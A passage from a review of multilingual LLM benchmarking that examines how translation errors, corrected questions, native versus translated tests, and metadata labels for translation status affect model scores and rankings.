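The Icelandic figures are a better guide to the quality of the text than to its effect on scores, which the researchers didn't measure. A model may well answer a clumsy question correctly. The reviewers also sometimes knew they were reading machine translation, and they agreed poorly on three of the benchmarks. Counting every edit as an error would exaggerate the problem further. In *P-MMEval* (2024), professional reviewers changed up to 82.5% of GPT-4o's translations in one dataset, but they were localising vocabulary as well as fixing errors.

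### What an error costs

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* estimates how much translation errors affect scores, while allowing for faults in the English originals. It uses 651 translated items from the MMLU, ARC and GSM8K parts of EU20, and 4,993 answers from eight models with 5.6 to 111 billion parameters. For every answer, the researchers also knew whether the same model had solved the English original. They left out HellaSwag because its wrong endings are deliberately odd, which makes real faults in the English hard to identify.

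They then fitted a logistic regression:

P(correct in translation) = σ(β_T·T + β_S·S + β_E·E + C).

T is 1 if the translation contains at least one marked error and 0 otherwise. S is 1 if GPT-5.2 found a fault in the English text, and E is 1 if the model answered the English version correctly. C adjusts for the language, the benchmark and the model, and σ converts the total into a probability. The coefficient β_T reflects how much less often models answer correctly when the translation has a marked error, other terms being equal.

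The table converts this into percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Each row uses a different method to decide which translations have errors. The last column repeats the analysis using only answers to items the model had solved in English.

| Errors marked by | All answers | English item solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −6.8 (−10.6 to −3.1) | −9.0 (−13.4 to −4.9) |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6.7 (−10.4 to −3.2) | −9.6 (−14.1 to −5.5) |
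| Llama 4 Scout | −7.5 (−12.5 to −2.7) | −10.7 (−16.6 to −4.9) |
| Mistral Large | −5.6 (−9.5 to −1.7) | −6.1 (−10.3 to −1.9) |
| xCOMET-XXL | −4.6 (−9.1 to 0.0) | −6.2 (−10.9 to −1.6) |

Translation errors changed the meaning of some items that models solved in English but not in translation. A French moral question has the answer option *Faux* (false) where the English has "Wrong", which turns a moral judgement into a factual one. A Danish science question refers to a shorter stopping time instead of stopping distance, and a Slovene maths problem replaces feet with metres.

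Faults in the original English questions made less difference. They lowered accuracy in translation by about 3.5 to 3.8 points over all answers, with intervals that include zero. Leaving S out of the equation changed the estimated drop in accuracy from a translation error by at most about half a point, so faults in the original questions don't explain that drop. Native benchmarks can have faults too. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes an audit of MILU, the native benchmark for Indian languages, that led to a corrected release.

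The 6.8-point loss applies only to items with a translation error. By GPT-5.2's markings, 63% of the answers involved such an item, so the average loss across all items is about 0.63 × 6.8, or 4.3 points. By the paper's counts, the models got 73.0% of all items right in English and 58.9% in translation, a gap of 14.1 points. On this estimate, translation errors account for roughly 30% of the gap.

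A second calculation gives lower figures. The researchers used their fitted models to predict what each AI system would have scored if no translation had contained an error. Averaged over the eight systems, the predicted gain was 4.1 points with Mistral Large's markings, 2.2 with GPT-5.2's and 1.2 with Llama 4 Scout's. Only the intervals for Mistral Large exclude zero. The GPT-5.2 figure is about half of the 4.3 points from the simple multiplication, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Together, the estimates suggest that translation errors cause roughly a tenth to a third of the gap in this sample.

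Even that range is uncertain because the study didn't correct any items and retest them. Long or complicated questions may be harder both to translate and to answer in a foreign language. Controlling for the English result removes only part of this problem, so the estimates could be too high. They could also be too low, since the automatic methods miss many errors and T gives a misplaced comma the same weight as a reversed meaning.

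The predicted scores rank the eight models in almost exactly the same order as the real scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the equation uses a single β_T for all the models, which assumes that errors affect them all in much the same way. The equation could therefore hardly have predicted large changes in rank.

### Correcting the questions

*Mind the Gap... or Not?* took a more direct approach by changing the test and rerunning the models. When most strong models failed a translated MGSM problem, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again and checked whether models could now solve it. If not, they repeated the process or reworded the English. In one problem they corrected, Artie rounds all his prices to the nearest dollar in the English version but rounds them up in the German.

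They also found a wrong answer in the English source. In one problem, Adrien earned 30% more than Lylah, but the answer key (95,200) is right only if Lylah earned 30% less than Adrien. The correct answer to the problem as worded is about 99,077. Such an error lowers scores in every language, so it doesn't by itself create a gap.

The script that read the answers did create a gap between languages. It came from a widely used page on Kaggle, a data science platform. It removed commas and treated a dot as a decimal point, so it would read "2.000", one way to write two thousand in French, as 2, and "18,00" as 1800. It also failed on Bengali numerals. Gemma 3 27B scored 45.2% in Bengali with the old script and 86.4% with the new one on the same questions.

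The researchers reported each change separately, so the gap can be split. The table, calculated from their results, shows the average gap in percentage points between English and the other ten languages.

| Model | Original | New script | New script and corrected questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −5.4 | −4.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | −5.4 | −3.9 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.5 | −5.2 | −0.5 |
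| GPT-5 Nano | −8.5 | −7.4 | −2.5 |
| GPT OSS 20B | −9.6 | −8.5 | −3.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −14.0 | −9.5 | −5.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −10.6 | −9.3 | −6.8 |

For the three strongest models, correcting the questions narrowed the gap by 3.6 to 4.7 points, nearly closing it. French was unusual in that GPT-5's gap shrank by 10.0 points with the new script alone and by another 6.4 with the corrected questions.

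The near-zero gaps are partly a product of the method. The researchers kept revising a problem until strong models could solve it, so those models were almost bound to do well on the final version. Some of the revised translations could have been accurate but awkward. Gemini 2.5 Flash later classified the changes. Most improved clarity and precision, and the second most common type corrected wrong values. The smaller models are a fairer test because they probably played no part in choosing which problems to revise. Their gaps shrank by 2.5 to 5.0 points on the revised questions, so the benefit wasn't limited to the models used to select the problems.

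Two smaller studies also tested models before and after people corrected the translations. Iseno, Ohashi and colleagues used Llama 4 Scout to translate ToMBench, a set of questions about what characters in short stories believe or intend, into Japanese (in *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). Five models scored an average of 6.5 points lower in Japanese than in English. Professional editors then fixed 354 errors in a sample of 60 questions. Four models' scores rose by 3.4 to 6.7 points and Claude's fell by 5.0, for an average gain of 3.3 points.

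That gain is only two questions out of 60, and the study gives no separate English score for the sample, so the remaining gap is unknown. On a second benchmark, based on conversations, the average change was close to zero. Wrong answers were more closely related to the number of errors in meaning than to the number of errors in fluency, which gives some support for fixing mistranslations first.

The other study, *Test Set Quality in Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Kranti, Bernier-Colborne and colleagues, 2025), checked recent multilingual test sets in French and Telugu by hand and compared several models' scores on the original and revised versions. In both languages, some scores differed by almost 10% between versions. Like GPT-5's result in French, this is the upper end of the range, not a typical effect. The French results do show that serious faults aren't limited to languages with little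 data. Kranti and colleagues recommend that developers keep revising test sets and consider giving each revision a version number.

### What correction leaves behind

Some large gaps remain on the corrected MGSM. GPT OSS 20B solved 99.6% of the problems in English and 81.2% in Swahili. Gemma 3 12B scored 12.0 points lower in Swahili than in English, and 11.6 points lower in Bengali. These models probably do have more trouble with these languages than with English. The strongest models may too, but when they solve 98% or more of the problems in every language, the test is too easy to show it. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* warns that harder benchmarks might still reveal large differences.

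Dawar and colleagues compared the gap on their best- and worst-translated database questions, as rated by COMET. It was 12.2 points on the best-translated third and 11.1 on the worst-translated third. If poor translation caused most of the gap, it should have been much smaller on the best translations. They acknowledge that COMET is too unreliable for this to rule out translation errors, but there is no sign that errors are the main cause.

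Corrected items are also still translations. In Lin and colleagues' terms, correction should reduce the error effect but can leave the cue effect in place. It does not change what a question is about, either. Ingimundarson and colleagues mention an ARC question on the causes of low rainfall in Nevada. Even in perfect Icelandic, it would be an odd question to ask a pupil in Iceland, and a count of translation errors would not include it.

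## Do translated benchmarks lead to the same conclusions as native ones?

Even a flawless translation keeps the subject matter of the original, so a model could score differently on it than on a test written in the target language. Whether that matters depends on what an evaluator wants to conclude: which model is best, how good a model is in a particular language, or which language most needs work. Two tests can agree on one of these and disagree on the others, as in this invented example.

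| | Translated test, Swedish | Translated test, Estonian | Native test, Swedish | Native test, Estonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70% | 55% | 75% |
| Model B | 70% | 60% | 45% | 65% |

Model A scores highest on every test. But its Swedish score is 25 points lower on the native test than on the translated one, and the language that seems to need work changes from Estonian to Swedish. Swedish may not actually be the weaker language, because the native Swedish questions may be harder than the Estonian ones.

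### Which model is best

The most thorough comparison of rankings is *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), which tested 29 models on about 2,800 MMLU questions that DeepL had translated into Estonian, Lithuanian, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. The models, all publicly downloadable, ranged from 0.36 to 123 billion parameters. The study also ran them on native tests in those languages, which gave seven pairs of one translated and one native test.

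The table gives Kendall's tau, which measures how closely the rankings agreed. Tau is the share of model pairs that both tests rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

| Native test | Questions | Rank agreement | Models in both top fives | Models in both top threes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
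| Skolprov (Swedish university entrance and health licensing exams) | 545 | 0.89 | 5 | 1 |
| Exam-ET (Estonian school exams) | 1,614 | 0.88 | 5 | 2 |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian part (local exams) | 534 | 0.87 | 5 | 1 |
| NRK-Quiz (quizzes from Norway's public broadcaster) | 3,600 | 0.85 | 4 | 1 |
| DanishCitizenTest (citizenship and residence tests) | 668 | 0.82 | 3 | 1 |
| INCLUDE, Estonian part | 224 | 0.72 | 3 | 2 |
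| SwedishFacts (Swedish people and events) | 1,292 | 0.51 | 3 | 1 |

The 29 models form 406 pairs. Ignoring ties, an agreement of 0.89 means that the two tests put about 384 of those pairs in the same order, and 0.51 means about 307.

Translated MMLU was therefore good at separating strong models from weak ones but much less reliable for identifying the best model. The translated MMLU and Skolprov rankings had the same five models at the top, but only one model was in the top three of both. Some of this disagreement is probably due to chance. A score of 80% on 545 questions has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so closely matched leaders could easily swap places on a second set of Swedish exam questions. Splitting each native test in half and comparing the rankings from the two halves would show how much agreement to expect.

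### Why rank agreement is weak evidence

A model with 123 billion parameters will beat one with 0.36 billion on almost any test. Two tests could therefore rank these models similarly even if they measured quite different things. To allow for this, Thellmann and colleagues fitted two equations for each pairing:

1. native score = a + b₁ × log(parameters) + b₂ × Belebele score
2. native score = a + b₁ × log(parameters) + b₂ × Belebele score + b₃ × translated MMLU score

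The first regression predicts a model's native score from its size and its reading ability in the language, as measured by Belebele. The second adds the model's translated MMLU score and re-estimates all the coefficients. The regressions are nested because the second includes every predictor in the first. If translated MMLU reflects only size and general command of the language, adding it should hardly improve the prediction.

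The rise in R², the share of the variation in native scores that an equation explains, measures the improvement. For Skolprov, R² rose from 0.856 to 0.984. Translated MMLU explained about 89% of the 14.4% of variation that the first equation left unexplained. The table gives the same figures for every pairing.

| Native test | R² without translated MMLU | Rise in R² | Share of the remainder explained | Evidence |
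|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | 0.856 | 0.128 | 89% | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 0.890 | 0.076 | 69% | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz | 0.934 | 0.041 | 62% | Robust |
| Exam-ET | 0.954 | 0.024 | 53% | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 0.818 | 0.059 | 32% | Marginal |
| DanishCitizenTest | 0.951 | 0.009 | 18% | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 0.353 | 0.035 | 5% | Null |

A result counted as robust if the improvement was statistically significant, the 95% interval for b₃ excluded zero, and b₃ stayed positive and significant when the researchers left out any one of the 17 model families. Marginal results were significant with all the models included but failed at least one of the other conditions. The Danish result, for example, was no longer significant without the Llama, Qwen or Cohere models. For SwedishFacts, the improvement was not significant and the interval for b₃ included zero.

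R² rises more for SwedishFacts than for Exam-ET, but it also had more room to rise. Size and Belebele had already explained 95% of the variation on Exam-ET and only 35% on SwedishFacts.

The Danish result is also less discouraging than the label "marginal" suggests. Belebele, itself translated from English, and model size together already accounted for 95% of the variation on the citizenship and residence tests, so MMLU had little left to add. The regressions show what a second translated test contributes after the first, which is a stricter requirement than predicting the native score well.

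Translated MMLU might predict native scores only because some models know MMLU's content well in any language. To test this, the researchers added each model's English MMLU score to both equations. Six of the seven pairings remained significant, so familiarity with MMLU is an unlikely explanation for those six. For SwedishFacts, the evidence became mixed, as the improvement was not significant (p = 0.092) but the interval for b₃ was now just above zero. However, the predictors overlap heavily, and 29 models are too few to separate their effects cleanly.

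### Local content or open-ended answers

Thellmann and colleagues think that translated MMLU works best where its content overlaps with the native test. Much of Skolprov overlaps with MMLU. Of its 545 questions, 340 come from licensing exams for health professions and 125 from a maths and physics test, all fields that MMLU covers. SwedishFacts asks about people and events specific to Sweden, which MMLU hardly covers.

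Content overlap explains the results for the tests in between less well. GPT-5.2 labelled 86% of the NRK-Quiz questions as culturally sensitive, yet the result for that test was robust. It gave the same label to only 17% of the Estonian INCLUDE questions, where the result was marginal, possibly because the test has just 224 questions. Content overlap is still a reasonable explanation, but seven pairings are too few to establish it.

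SwedishFacts is also the only one of the seven tests in which a model has to write its own answer instead of choosing an option. A model that knows the answer but words it badly would lose points only on SwedishFacts. The low agreement could therefore come from the Swedish content, the format or both.

*MultiLoKo* gives some reason to suspect the format. All its questions, whether native or translated from English, are about local topics and require short written answers. With the format held constant, its 11 models ranked in the same order on both sets. This is weak evidence because the ranking uses scores averaged over many languages, which hides disagreements within individual languages. The averages also ranged from 2.5% to 34.4%, so most of the order was unlikely to change, although the top three models were within half a point of each other and could easily have swapped places. A multiple-choice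 version of SwedishFacts would be a more direct test.

### A different winner in Chinese

Lin and colleagues found a clearer change in ranking among six models that were closer in ability. They compared accuracy on their 228 translated MMMLU questions with accuracy on the Chinese part of INCLUDE, which has 545 questions from Chinese exams.

| Model | Translated MMMLU | Native INCLUDE | Native minus translated (95% interval) |
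|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80.3% | 79.1% | −1.2 (−7.6 to +5.7) |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 78.2% | −0.2 (−6.5 to +6.4) |
| DeepSeek chat | 76.7% | 84.5% | +7.8 (+1.5 to +14.3) |
| Qwen-Max | 72.7% | 85.1% | +12.5 (+5.9 to +19.0) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 64.5% | −2.9 (−10.1 to +4.3) |
| GLM-4.5 | 61.2% | 57.2% | −4.0 (−11.5 to +3.7) |

Qwen-Max rose from fourth on the translated test to first on the native one, and five of the 15 pairs of models changed order. GPT-5.4-mini's first place on the translated test is doubtful because its 80.3% score excludes the 17.5% of questions for which it gave no readable answer. But replacing it with GPT-4o wouldn't change the main pattern, in which an OpenAI model leads on the translated test and two Chinese models lead on the native one.

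The two tests have different questions, so translation may not be the cause. MMMLU covers academic subjects from an American perspective, while INCLUDE uses regional exams. Qwen and DeepSeek may have learned more about China, or they may have been trained on more exam questions of this kind, perhaps including some from the test. For someone choosing a model to tutor Chinese students, greater knowledge of the curriculum is a good reason to prefer the native result, but memorised questions are not. GLM-4.5 is also a Chinese model but scored slightly lower on the native test, so not all three had the advantage.

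### Agreement with people's preferences

Another way to choose between two conflicting rankings is to see which is closer to people's judgments. Wu and colleagues compared how 30 models rank on several benchmarks with how they rank on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The table shows the rank correlations for Chinese.

| Benchmark in Chinese | Origin | Correlation with human rankings |
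|---|---|---|
| MGSM (maths) | Translated | 0.86 |
| ARC (school science) | Translated | 0.82 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | Native | 0.68 |
| Global MMLU | Translated | 0.49 |
| MMLU, an older translation | Translated | 0.47 |
| XNLI (relations between sentences) | Translated | 0.23 |
| XQuAD (questions about a passage) | Translated | 0.11 |

Wu and colleagues conclude from the difference between the correlations, 0.47 for translated MMLU and 0.68 for CMMLU, that translating English benchmarks isn't enough and that developers need local ones. The comparison is sensible because CMMLU is a native counterpart to MMLU, but it rests on a single native benchmark in one language. With 30 models, the 95% intervals are also wide, roughly 0.1 to 0.7 for translated MMLU and 0.4 to 0.8 for CMMLU. The difference is probably more certain than that overlap suggests, because both correlations come from the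 same models.

The rest of the table weakens the general conclusion, because two translated benchmarks agreed with people better than the native one did. Across all the translated benchmarks, agreement with people ranged from 0.11 to 0.86. A test's subject seems to matter much more than whether it was translated. Agreement with voters also doesn't show that a benchmark measures knowledge accurately. Chatbot users mostly want help with writing, so a ranking based on their votes partly reflects style.

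The *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), the source of Exam-ET, also reports a correlation of 0.86 between human ratings and scores on its school exams. This shows that a native exam can predict people's preferences well, but the comparison didn't include a translated exam, so it can't show whether a native one predicts them better. Translated MMLU might have done almost as well, since its ranking closely matched Exam-ET's in the study by Thellmann and colleagues. The raters judged the models' answers to 57 questions, 47 of which came from an English set, so the human ratings weren't purely native.

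### Questions that depend on culture

If local knowledge causes the disagreements, separating the questions that need cultural knowledge from the others might help. For *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), 200 annotators labeled 2,850 English MMLU questions, 50 from each of the 57 subjects. At least three annotators judged whether each question required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of them chose one of these, and as culturally agnostic, or neutral, if not. The researchers then copied the labels to the translations in 41 languages.

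They found that 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive. Of the questions tagged with a single culture, 86.5% required knowledge of Western culture, and of those tagged with a single region, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. All the questions in the Moral Scenarios subject are culturally sensitive because the instructions refer to moral standards in the US. A high score on the culturally sensitive questions in Swahili therefore mainly shows that a model can answer questions about America in Swahili, and is very little evidence that it knows about East Africa.

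Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models separately on the neutral and the culturally sensitive questions, then compared each ranking with the one for all 2,850 questions. On average across languages, 3.4 models changed rank on the neutral questions, by a total of 3.7 places, and 5.7 changed rank on the culturally sensitive questions, by a total of 7.3 places. Singh and colleagues see this as evidence that culture distorts rankings.

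The two sets of questions differ in size and subject, which would produce such a difference even if culture had no effect. Neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so their ranking is bound to resemble the overall one more closely, while the ranking on only 792 culturally sensitive questions is noisier. More than half of the culturally sensitive questions are in the humanities, compared with a tenth of the neutral ones, so a model that is relatively good at philosophy would rise for reasons unrelated to culture. The changes are also small, since even 7.3 places across 14 models is only about half a place per model.

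Thellmann and colleagues avoided the first two problems by comparing equal numbers of neutral and culturally sensitive questions. In English and all five translations, the two rankings of their 29 models agreed closely, with a tau of 0.91 to 0.94. However, their models differed more in size, which makes agreement easier. Culturally sensitive questions about America still seem to give rankings similar to those from neutral questions, but they can't replace questions about the countries where people speak the language of the translation.

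### How good a model is in one language

Even when a translated benchmark ranks models accurately, its scores may not be accurate, and a large lead on it can shrink to a small one on a native test. In Thellmann and colleagues' second equation, ten more points on translated MMLU corresponded to about 10.6 more on Skolprov, 4.6 on NRK-Quiz and 1.4 on SwedishFacts, for models with the same size and Belebele score.

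*MultiLoKo* measures the difference in scores directly with what its developers call the locality effect:

locality effect = accuracy on native questions − accuracy on questions translated from English.

The mother tongue effect compares the same questions in two languages, whereas the locality effect compares different questions in the same language. If a model gets 30% of the native Swedish questions right and 42% of the English questions translated into Swedish, the locality effect is −12 points. The paper defines the sign both ways, but its results fit only if the translated score is subtracted from the native one, as here. With the opposite sign, its averages would put Llama 3.1 405B ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash on the translated questions, and the ranking would no longer match the one on the native questions.

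Averaged over languages, the effect was small, between −3.3 and +0.8 points depending on the model. In single languages it was often large:

| Model | Average | Lowest in one language | Highest in one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.4 | −22 | +14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.4 | −21 | +15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | +0.6 | −13 | +17 |

In one language, GPT-4o scored 22 points lower on native questions than on translated ones. Chance can explain some of the smaller differences, because with 250 questions in each set, a model that gets about a third right could score eight points higher on one set than on the other. A 22-point difference is too large to be due to chance, even as the most extreme of 30 results.

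The translated score was not necessarily 22 points too high, because the translated questions cover topics local to English speakers, while the native ones cover topics local to the language's own speakers. The two sets also had different writers, who may have made their questions easier or harder. Neither score therefore measures only the model's ability in the language. The native score better shows how well a model answers questions about Sweden in Swedish, and the translated score better shows how well it answers questions about Britain or America in Swedish.

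### Which language needs work

The order of languages from easiest to hardest also changed. Averaged over the models, the rank correlation between the native and translated orders was 0.78. For individual models, it ranged from 0.45 for Qwen2.5 72B to 0.88 for the chat version of Mixtral 8x22B. *MultiLoKo* concludes that translated questions may be adequate for comparing models but not for deciding which languages to improve.

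The second half of that conclusion holds only if the native order is a better guide, which is doubtful. Tagalog had the second-highest average score on the native questions. The developers suspect that the Tagalog questions were simpler, not that the models are exceptionally good at Tagalog. If they're right, a company that relied on the native scores would overlook a language that might need work.

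*Global PIQA* (2025) shows the same problem in a benchmark of everyday common sense. The native part has 100 questions in each of 136 language varieties, and about 60% of them involve something culturally specific, such as a local dish or custom. The parallel part has 103 questions, written in English to be as free of local culture as possible. Gemini models translated them into 131 varieties, and native speakers corrected the translations. The table gives the best model's score in six African languages.

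| Language | Translated questions | Native questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% |
| Lingala | 92% | 72% |
| Urhobo | 66% | 89% |
| Isoko | 60% | 96% |
| Idoma | 37% | 75% |
| Ekpeye | 33% | 65% |

The translated questions suggest that Isoko needs a lot of work and Lingala very little, while the native questions suggest the reverse. Part of the difference comes from guessing, because the native questions have two options and the translated ones have four, but the conflict remains after adjusting for this. On a scale where 0% is random guessing and 100% is a perfect score, the best result in Isoko is 47% on the translated questions and 92% on the native ones. In Lingala, the best result is 89% on the translated questions and 44% on the native ones.

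*Global PIQA* interprets the Lingala and Malagasy results as a sign that models know the languages better than the cultures. That may be right, but these two languages had the largest drops of the 126 varieties in both parts, so chance probably exaggerates the drops. The paper also warns that the native questions vary considerably in difficulty. The models are probably weak in Idoma and Ekpeye. Native speakers had to change more than 200 characters per question in Gemini's translations into each, compared with an average of 25 across all languages. On the native questions alone, the models would have seemed about as good at Idoma as at Malagasy.

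### The case for translated tests

The main argument for translated tests, which Longpre and colleagues made against TyDi, is that when every language has the same questions, a lower score can't come from a different choice of questions. It could still come from the translation or from chance, but developers can check the translation and add more questions. Checking can't remove the differences between a Thai exam and an English one, so native tests can't show on their own which language is a model's weakest, as the Tagalog result illustrates.

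Much of what people want from a model also doesn't depend on where they live. Kidneys work the same way in Sweden and America, which is probably why a translated American test predicted results on Swedish licensing exams so well. Wu and colleagues sorted 10,000 user requests in each of six languages and found that people wanted much the same things in all six. Writing tasks made up 30% to 45% of the requests, usually followed by common-sense questions and programming. The requests came from websites popular with researchers, so other users may want different things. But if local facts are a small part of ordinary use, a test made up entirely of them is a poor measure of how useful a model is.

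### The case for native tests

A translated test covers only the knowledge that the original covers. A model could know nothing about the Danish constitution and lose no marks on a Danish translation of MMLU. It could also lose marks for not knowing American law, which few Danish users will ask about. A native test can include what people in a country are expected to know, and its questions are worded the way they would ask them. It also avoids mistranslations and leftover English phrasing.

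Parallel tests also have to leave out whatever some of their languages can't express. *Global PIQA* dropped a question about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. It removed two more from the Ekpeye version because the language has no words for north, south, east and west. A test that covers more languages is more limited to what they have in common, so it can reveal less about how well a model understands what is distinctive in any of them.

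The choice of test can affect the models, since developers try to improve the scores they report. Singh and colleagues warn that if translated MMLU becomes the standard, developers will optimise models for its Western content in every language. A model's Yoruba score could then rise because it had learned more American history, even if it knew no more about Nigeria. Close agreement between today's rankings does little to rule this out, because developers may not yet have tuned the ranked models to the translated test.

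## How is translation status recorded, and what do present labels leave out?

An evaluator choosing between a translated and a native test needs to know which is which. A question's translation status covers whether anyone translated it, from which language, by what method and with what checks. Developers can describe these facts in a paper or put them in labels that software can read. If they do neither clearly, other people have to piece the facts together, as happened in the audit of 51 benchmarks. Yu, Asai and colleagues (2022) classified 156 datasets by hand for *Beyond Counting Datasets*, which took three team members from December 2021 to March 2022.

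### How the text was made

Hugging Face is a website where developers share models and datasets. Each dataset can have a card, a description that starts with machine-readable fields. Hugging Face's *Repository Cards* documents three fields that could record part of a dataset's translation status.

| Field | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| multilinguality | monolingual, multilingual, translation, other |
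| language_creators | found, crowdsourced, expert-generated, machine-generated, other |
| source_datasets | original, extended |

All three are optional, and none fits a translated benchmark well. If professionals translated MMLU into German, the closest value for language_creators is "expert-generated", which would also suit a test written by German teachers. If DeepL translated it, the closest is "machine-generated", which would also suit questions generated by a language model. The documentation doesn't define "translation", which could mean a translated test or a set of sentence pairs for training translation systems.

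Hugging Face's current guide to writing dataset cards, *Dataset Cards*, gives an example with fields for language, name, tags, licence and task type, but none for translation. A developer who follows this example would have to mention translation in the free text or make up a tag.

MTEB has more specific labels. It is a collection of tests for text embeddings, the lists of numbers that search engines and other software use to represent what a text means. Every task in it has a field called sample_creation, for which MTEB's *Tasks*, its documentation as of October 2025, allows 11 values. Six of them describe translations:

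- human-translated
- human-translated and localized
- machine-translated
- machine-translated and verified
- machine-translated and localized
- machine-translated and LM verified

The other five are "found", "created", "LM-generated and verified", "rendered" and "multiple". The list usefully separates checks by a language model ("LM verified") from other checks. In Lin and colleagues' rewriting test, for instance, GPT-4o passed several items that a human reviewer rejected. But "verified" has no minimum standard, so it could mean that a professional edited every item or that a volunteer glanced at 20 of them.

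Vintar and colleagues proposed a set of six descriptors in October 2025, as part of a plan for a registry of European benchmarks.

| Descriptor | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Original | Someone created the dataset in its own language by any method except translation, such as collecting exam questions |
| Machine translation | A translation service or language model produced the text, even if another model then revised it |
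| Machine translation and human revision | A person, professional or not, revised the machine's output |
| Human translation | People translated and revised the whole dataset |
| Full localization | Professionals translated the dataset and adapted it fully to the language and culture, which may mean replacing or removing items |
| Other | The developers used another method, which they should describe |

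Vintar and colleagues advise developers to apply every label that fits, because many teams machine-translate an English benchmark and then have people revise only a small part of it. Such a dataset would get both the second and the third label. MTEB allows only one value per task, so the dataset's value there would have to be "multiple" or the closest match. Vintar and colleagues also want developers who use machine translation to specify the tools and the workflow.

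Two labels still don't show which items people revised, or how many. Some datasets also don't fit the categories neatly. A language model localised Miðeind's Icelandic version of ARC, so "full localization" would be the wrong label, though MTEB has a value for this case. Because "human translation" requires revision by people, a single translator's unchecked work would probably have to go under "other".

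### What the text was translated from

None of the labels so far shows the direction of translation. "Human translation" on an English test could mean that the questions were first written in Korean, or that they were written in English, translated into Korean and then translated back. MTEB's second field, adapted_from, names any earlier dataset a task is based on, and a reader can look up that dataset's language. However, the field also covers datasets that are only samples of others, and the software's check for complete metadata skips it, so a task labelled "machine-translated" can count as fully documented even if adapted_from is blank.

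Some of this information is lost when MTEB's software writes a Hugging Face card from its own records. If the creation method contains the word "translated", the software puts "translated" in the multilinguality field instead of "monolingual" or "multilingual", so human and machine translations get the same value. Hugging Face's documented value is "translation", so a search for it would probably miss these datasets.

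The scheme that Yu and colleagues used for their survey records the direction of translation better. One field gives the language in which the developers collected the text: English, the dataset's own language, both, another language, or not mentioned. Another gives the type of translation: automatic, by one of the dataset's authors, by someone else, none, or unclear. A Korean dataset with English source text and automatic translation must have been translated from English to Korean. The value "unclear" is also useful, because a blank could mean either that nobody translated the text or that nobody knows. Yu and colleagues found that 33 of the 156 datasets in their survey involved translation.

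Test files from WMT, the machine translation competition, record less about each text, but they label each document separately with its original language. Zhang and Toral used these labels to separate original text from translationese, which they could not have done with a single label marking the whole set as mixed.

*MultiLoKo* avoids the problem by keeping native questions, human translations and Google's translations in separate sets, and it further divides the translations by direction. This works well as long as every question in a set was produced in the same way.

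The closest existing model for recording each translation is *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for predicting whom AI policies will affect and how. It contains 1,233 laws and other policy documents, 71 of them stored in languages other than English. It keeps any English translation alongside the original as a separate document, marked as a translation, with its own language code and a SHA-256 fingerprint of the original. SHA-256 is a standard way to compute a short code from a text, and changing even one comma changes the code. If someone later edits the original, its code will no longer match the one stored with the translation, which shows that the translation belongs to an earlier version.

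The benchmark's records are careful but still have gaps. Le and colleagues obtained some Chinese policies from English-language publishers and count them as English because the stored text is English, so anyone searching the records for translations would miss them. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. Its text gives 57 machine translations and 12 documents without an English version, while its table gives 51 and 17. Adding the three translations published by official bodies or established translators brings the text's total to 72 documents and the table's to 71, which is correct. Since each translation has its own entry, recounting the files should resolve the discrepancy.

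The table compares what the records contain.

| Record | Describes | Source language | Method | Translation system | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face card | Dataset | No | Vaguely | No | No |
| MTEB | Task | Only through the source dataset, if named | Yes | No | Whether, but not how much |
| Yu and colleagues | Dataset | Usually | Yes | No | No |
| Vintar and colleagues | Dataset | No | Yes | Yes | Whether, but not how much |
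| WMT attribute | Document | Yes | No | No | No |
| Le and colleagues | Each translation | Yes | Yes | Yes, one for all | No |

### Labels that decide which tests count

Some projects use labels to choose which results to publish. MTEB's documentation gives filtering out machine-translated datasets as an example use of its creation field. Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) applied such a filter in *MMTEB* when building a multilingual benchmark from the collection. They started with 550 tasks and removed datasets that were machine-translated, had unclear licences or were highly specialised, which left 343. They then dropped tasks whose results could be predicted well from the other tasks, which left about 130. The paper gives one total for the three reasons in the first step, so the number removed for machine translation alone isn't known.

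This rule applied to one benchmark, not the whole collection. As of March 2026, MTEB's contributor guide, *Adding a Dataset*, requires contributors to fill in the metadata and run two models on the new task, but it sets no condition on machine translation, checked or unchecked. The task-selection function can filter by language, script, subject area and other properties. As of October 2025, it had no filter for how the text was made, so users who wanted to exclude machine translations had to write their own.

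EuroEval, one of the two leaderboards with Icelandic tests, marks some benchmarks as "unofficial", but this label doesn't reliably identify machine-translated tests. Ingimundarson and colleagues found no explanation of the criteria on its website and concluded that the label apparently means the leaderboard doesn't show the results. The official list omits the machine-translated Icelandic versions of ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, but it also omits Belebele, which its developers describe as a human translation, and a test based on proofread Icelandic texts, which involved no translation. The list does include the human-translated Winogrande. Researchers can still run the unofficial tests with EuroEval's software, and scores published elsewhere may not carry the label.

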